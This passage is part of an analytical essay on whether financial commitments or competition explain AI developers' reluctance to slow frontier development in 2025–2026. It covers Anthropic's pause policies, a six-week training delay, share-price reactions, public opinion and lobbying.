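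David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, was the most open in citing the AI boom as a reason not to slow down. In November 2025 he cited a report that AI investment accounted for about half of recent American growth. He wrote that a reversal would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable. In May 2026 he wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* that Sacks had also attacked efforts to slow AI at a meeting with lawmakers while still in office.

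The May remark relied on a claim that AI had produced 75% of growth in the first quarter. Bove gets a similar share from official figures, but only by counting all spending on computers, software and research and not subtracting imports. The figure measures investment rather than progress, so a pause in training would halt that investment only if companies also stopped building data centres.

It is hard to tell whether the boom changed Sacks's mind. He took a largely deregulatory approach throughout his time in office, so growth may just have been a convenient argument for it. But he clearly expected the argument to persuade others, since he added, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is."

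Earlier in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help pay for AI infrastructure. After an outcry, Friar withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centres. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that America had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. When some readers took his recession warning as support for a bailout, he replied that he had already opposed one and did not think anyone needed it.

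His argument works if one developer fails alone. But in Farhi and Tirole's model, a government finds it hardest to refuse a rescue when many companies fail together, which is closer to what Sacks warned about. An official who has ruled out bailouts and expects a recession if AI investment reverses has more reason to keep the boom going, and so could be more hostile to a slowdown.

Sacks's warnings did not stop the Trump administration from restricting the industry. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June 2026 the administration pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then limited access to OpenAI's. A sales ban costs a developer revenue immediately, whereas a pause in training does not. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which may partly explain the restrictions on Anthropic but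 not those on OpenAI.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the dangers of stronger models. In it, the company promised to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise. Investors valued it at $380 billion by the time it removed the promise.

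Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it were leading the field and the risk of a catastrophe were material, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to promise to stop alone while competitors carried on.

The first condition fits Kaplan's explanation. A leading developer can wait a while without falling behind, but it owes its suppliers the same amount whether it leads or not. A company worried mainly about its bills would have no particular reason to pause only when ahead. But a company that never wanted to pause might choose conditions it rarely expected to meet. Competition and Anthropic's value also grew over the same years, so the timing can't show which was responsible.

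### Calls for a brake in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed draft papers for a stock market listing. Anthropic wanted the leading developers to coordinate and, according to a summary by Fudan University, thought that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less.

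Fortune (2026) reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of stirring up hype before its listing. If they were right, the company expected investors to take a warning about its technology as a sign that the technology was powerful. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety rules to hold back its rivals, which it denies. Both suspicions are about ways to profit from calling for a pause, so the call alone is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss to slow down.

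The staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July, with 1,386 signatures. The signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping companies and countries from slowing alone, and did not mention investors or computing contracts. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so a large financial stake does not prevent people from wanting a way to slow AI development. But they are a self-selected group, and their shares would be at risk only if somebody used it.

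After a security incident that July, Altman said OpenAI had been forced to pause its model training, according to Axios. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes this more narrowly as a pause in parts of its frontier-model development. OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to stop, even though it had over $1 trillion of deals with suppliers.

The pause shows that a heavily committed developer can stop training for a short time, but it is not good evidence that OpenAI would accept a long stop. OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop, as a factory does when it halts a production line to repair a fault, and it released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Slowing down would be much harder when the models are selling well and nothing has visibly gone wrong. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that September that no laboratory had solved safety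 well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### The replies to Amodei's first essay

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down in three steps. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The second would require agreement among developers in democratic countries, with government help, and the third would require agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei argued that coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", the losses that worried developers most.

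By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, and Microsoft's chief executive had supported the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let in outside evaluators too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that xAI's Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", while DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. The main dissenter was Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued two days before the essay that companies should get the engineering right internally instead of slowing down.

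The American government was less receptive. Earlier that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His job includes watching over markets and government borrowing, so he had an obvious reason to mention the danger of a crash if that was his main worry. But he may have thought China would sound like a better reason than share prices.

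The White House later backed outside evaluators across the AI industry in an accord on superintelligence. It also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. These measures could make a future slowdown easier to verify, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic still offered to take only one step on its own, which was to let in outside evaluators. A prospectus is better evidence of a company's plans than an essay, because the company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

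Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An investor who read these warnings had less reason to be surprised by a safety delay.

Anthropic's directors also have more legal freedom to slow down than most directors. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains. Shareholders would find it hard to show that a pause was unlawful just because it reduced profits, but this duty does not require the directors to pause.

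### The six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had not told investors to expect this. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its start moved from November to January.

Anthropic wanted to use the delay to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the delay could last longer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait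 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wanted a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because a developer could lose much of its lead in six weeks without much change in when dangerous AI arrives. The company's other research continues during the delay, and the next model can benefit from it.

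The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated their effect:

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | |
| 14-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later; nearly all office work 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
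| 60-day wait after each model | | Superintelligence 126 days later |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | Full automation of AI research 2 months later; nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later | |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of the first of those years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

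This was also an easy test for Anthropic's finances. Its other research could use the computing power meant for pretraining, so little of what it was paying for had to sit idle. Anthropic mainly gave up six weeks of its lead and the work of the people it moved.

Anthropic announced the delay only after it had sold about $79 billion of shares, which suggests that the need for money can affect when a company slows down. The indebted oil companies similarly hurried before talks with their banks and slowed down afterwards. But this is a single case, and Anthropic had not planned to start training until November anyway.

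### What happened to the share price

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, though they should have fallen if investors hated slowdowns. They were up roughly 7% when the market opened and 15.9% by the close, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value.

Economists test the effect of news with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement with what it would probably have done otherwise. They normally use months of past prices to estimate how closely the share follows the market. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, so any estimate involves guesswork. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The table shows how much of Anthropic's rise the market could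 explain:

| How strongly Anthropic's shares follow the Nasdaq | Expected rise | Rise left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| They move by the same percentage | 1.5% | 14.4 points |
| They move twice as much | 2.9% | 13.0 points |
| They move 4.75 times as much, as on the previous trading day | 6.9% | 9.0 points |

The remaining rise had several possible causes besides the delay:

- **A rebound.** The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, as Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) notes. They then rose 11% on Friday 27 November, before anyone had heard about the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).
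- **Revenue.** The Chinese finance portal 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) reported market rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations.
- **Encryption.** Over the weekend, people in the industry had heard that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption. Cybersecurity shares rose by about 8–12% on Monday, as the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

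The delay might even have lowered the price by a few points while the other news raised it. Amodei published the essay before trading began, so investors could respond to it at the opening, but more than half of the rise came later. The 7% rise at the opening is therefore a better starting point than the full 15.9% for judging the delay's effect, though the rumours were already spreading by then.

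Even with no other news, the test could not have detected a modest loss. If the delay made all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six weeks late, the company would lose just over 1% of its value at a discount rate of 10% a year. That is far too little to notice in a share that had moved 11% the day before. The test does suggest that few investors expected the delay to make Anthropic lose its place in the industry, since the share price would probably have fallen sharply if many had.

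If a longer delay pushed all profits back a year, the same calculation gives a loss of about 10%, not counting any customers who left for rivals. If a pause also convinced investors that Anthropic would grow much more slowly, and they paid 11 times its yearly revenue instead of about 22, the shares would lose half their value even if every customer stayed.

An industry-wide pause would protect Anthropic from losing customers to rivals, but it would hurt the companies that supply all AI developers. On 30 November Nvidia's shares rose 1.4% and Broadcom's 3.8%, so investors evidently did not expect developers as a group to buy fewer chips. Investors seem to have been more worried about government limits. AP lists the chance of tougher restrictions, after Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, among the reasons for November's sharp swings in AI shares. It also lists high interest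 rates and doubts about AI profits, so the swings are only weak evidence of how much a compulsory slowdown would cost.

### Voters, campaign money and new laws

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. More than half of families own shares, so many of the people who said "too fast" must own part of the industry. They were worried despite their investments, but the pollsters did not ask whether they would accept a fall in share prices.

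Opponents of AI development have had the most success in stopping data centres. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year, and the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a plan to annex land for a large one. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of that year. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and within a year the idea had helped candidates win elections for governor in Texas and Georgia.

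Mancur Olson's argument about small groups helps explain these successes. People who live beside a planned data centre may face noise, higher electricity bills and water shortages, so they have as strong a reason to organise as the company does. They can also act before the company has spent most of the money.

A local ban on new data centres does little to slow AI if the developer can build elsewhere. If many states had bans, computing power would become scarcer and training would probably slow. But the owners of existing data centres could then charge more for their use, so some people who have already invested in AI could end up supporting a ban on new construction.

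Companies and investors have also tried to influence elections. In August 2025 the campaign group Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favoured light, national regulation of AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. People with a lot of money in AI therefore funded both sides, but the side that opposed strict rules received much more.

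This spending did not stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California and New York later passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but these laws do not limit how fast developers can train new models.

Amodei's proposed federal law would do that, and he wants states to remain free to go further. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also supports three pending bills, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. These are meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. If they worked, they would weaken the argument that America cannot slow down because of China. They would also reduce American chip companies' sales, so Nvidia has a financial reason to oppose both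 a slowdown and the restrictions that would make one safer.

### Comparing finance with competition

If committed money were the main obstacle, developers with heavy commitments should resist a slowdown more than companies that can pay for AI out of their profits. Their responses in 2026 don't fit this pattern:

| Company | Financial position | Response to slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very large commitments, but plenty of cash | Called for an industry-wide slowdown; delayed one training run |
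| OpenAI | Very large commitments | Agreed; had earlier paused some training |
| Google | Large profits from other business | DeepMind's head agreed with the direction |
| Microsoft | Large profits from other business | Chief executive agreed |
| Nvidia | Large profits from selling AI chips | Chief executive disagreed |

The two developers with the largest financial commitments took the clearest steps to slow down, while the strongest objection came from Nvidia, which is very profitable. A company's position on a slowdown may therefore depend more on what it sells than on its financial obligations. Nvidia earns money when developers expand, whichever of them is winning, so a joint slowdown would hurt it without giving it much relief from competition.

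Five companies are far too few to answer the question, and they differ in other ways. Anthropic's founders have worried about AI safety since before they started the company, and OpenAI paused because of an incident. Anthropic also had enough cash to survive a one-year pause, so it is a poor example of a developer whose contracts prevent it from pausing. A better test would be a developer with large payments due, little cash and no recent accident that had to choose whether to slow down while its investors were considering giving it more money.

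Heavily committed developers may have a particular reason to favor a joint slowdown, since it would cut what they spend on keeping up with one another. If so, their commitments would make them less willing to slow down alone but more willing to sign an agreement. Google can afford to keep competing for longer, so it has less to gain from a joint slowdown.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital "bets on speed", partly on the grounds that investors can't take back what companies have already built. That point is weak, because a finished data centre can serve customers with existing models. Their stronger argument is that the value of the remaining investment depends on speed, since much of Anthropic's share price depends on future growth. But outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders.

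The same paper partly answers its own argument by pointing out that pension funds and other large investors can refuse to fund a developer that can't show who has the authority to stop a dangerous system. Hospitals and banks could likewise refuse to buy from it, because they have to defend the decisions they make with AI. A careful developer might then sell more. This would reward developers for giving someone the authority to stop a system, but they could do that and still race. The paper also says that if investors and customers don't demand these controls, the first developer to accept them will pay for them and get nothing in return.

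Competition explains the public statements better than fear of financial loss does. Company heads and employees repeatedly said that they could not slow down much alone but would support doing so together. This evidence is limited because they give up almost nothing by saying so while there is no binding agreement to sign.

Lobbying costs more than public statements and reflects less well on the companies. Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A rule that applied to every developer would not put OpenAI behind its American rivals, so competition with them is a poor explanation for its lobbying. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its revenue, but it could also have disliked the details of the proposals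 or preferred one national law to fifty state laws. Its response to a national law that set a binding limit on the pace of AI development would be much better evidence of its motives.
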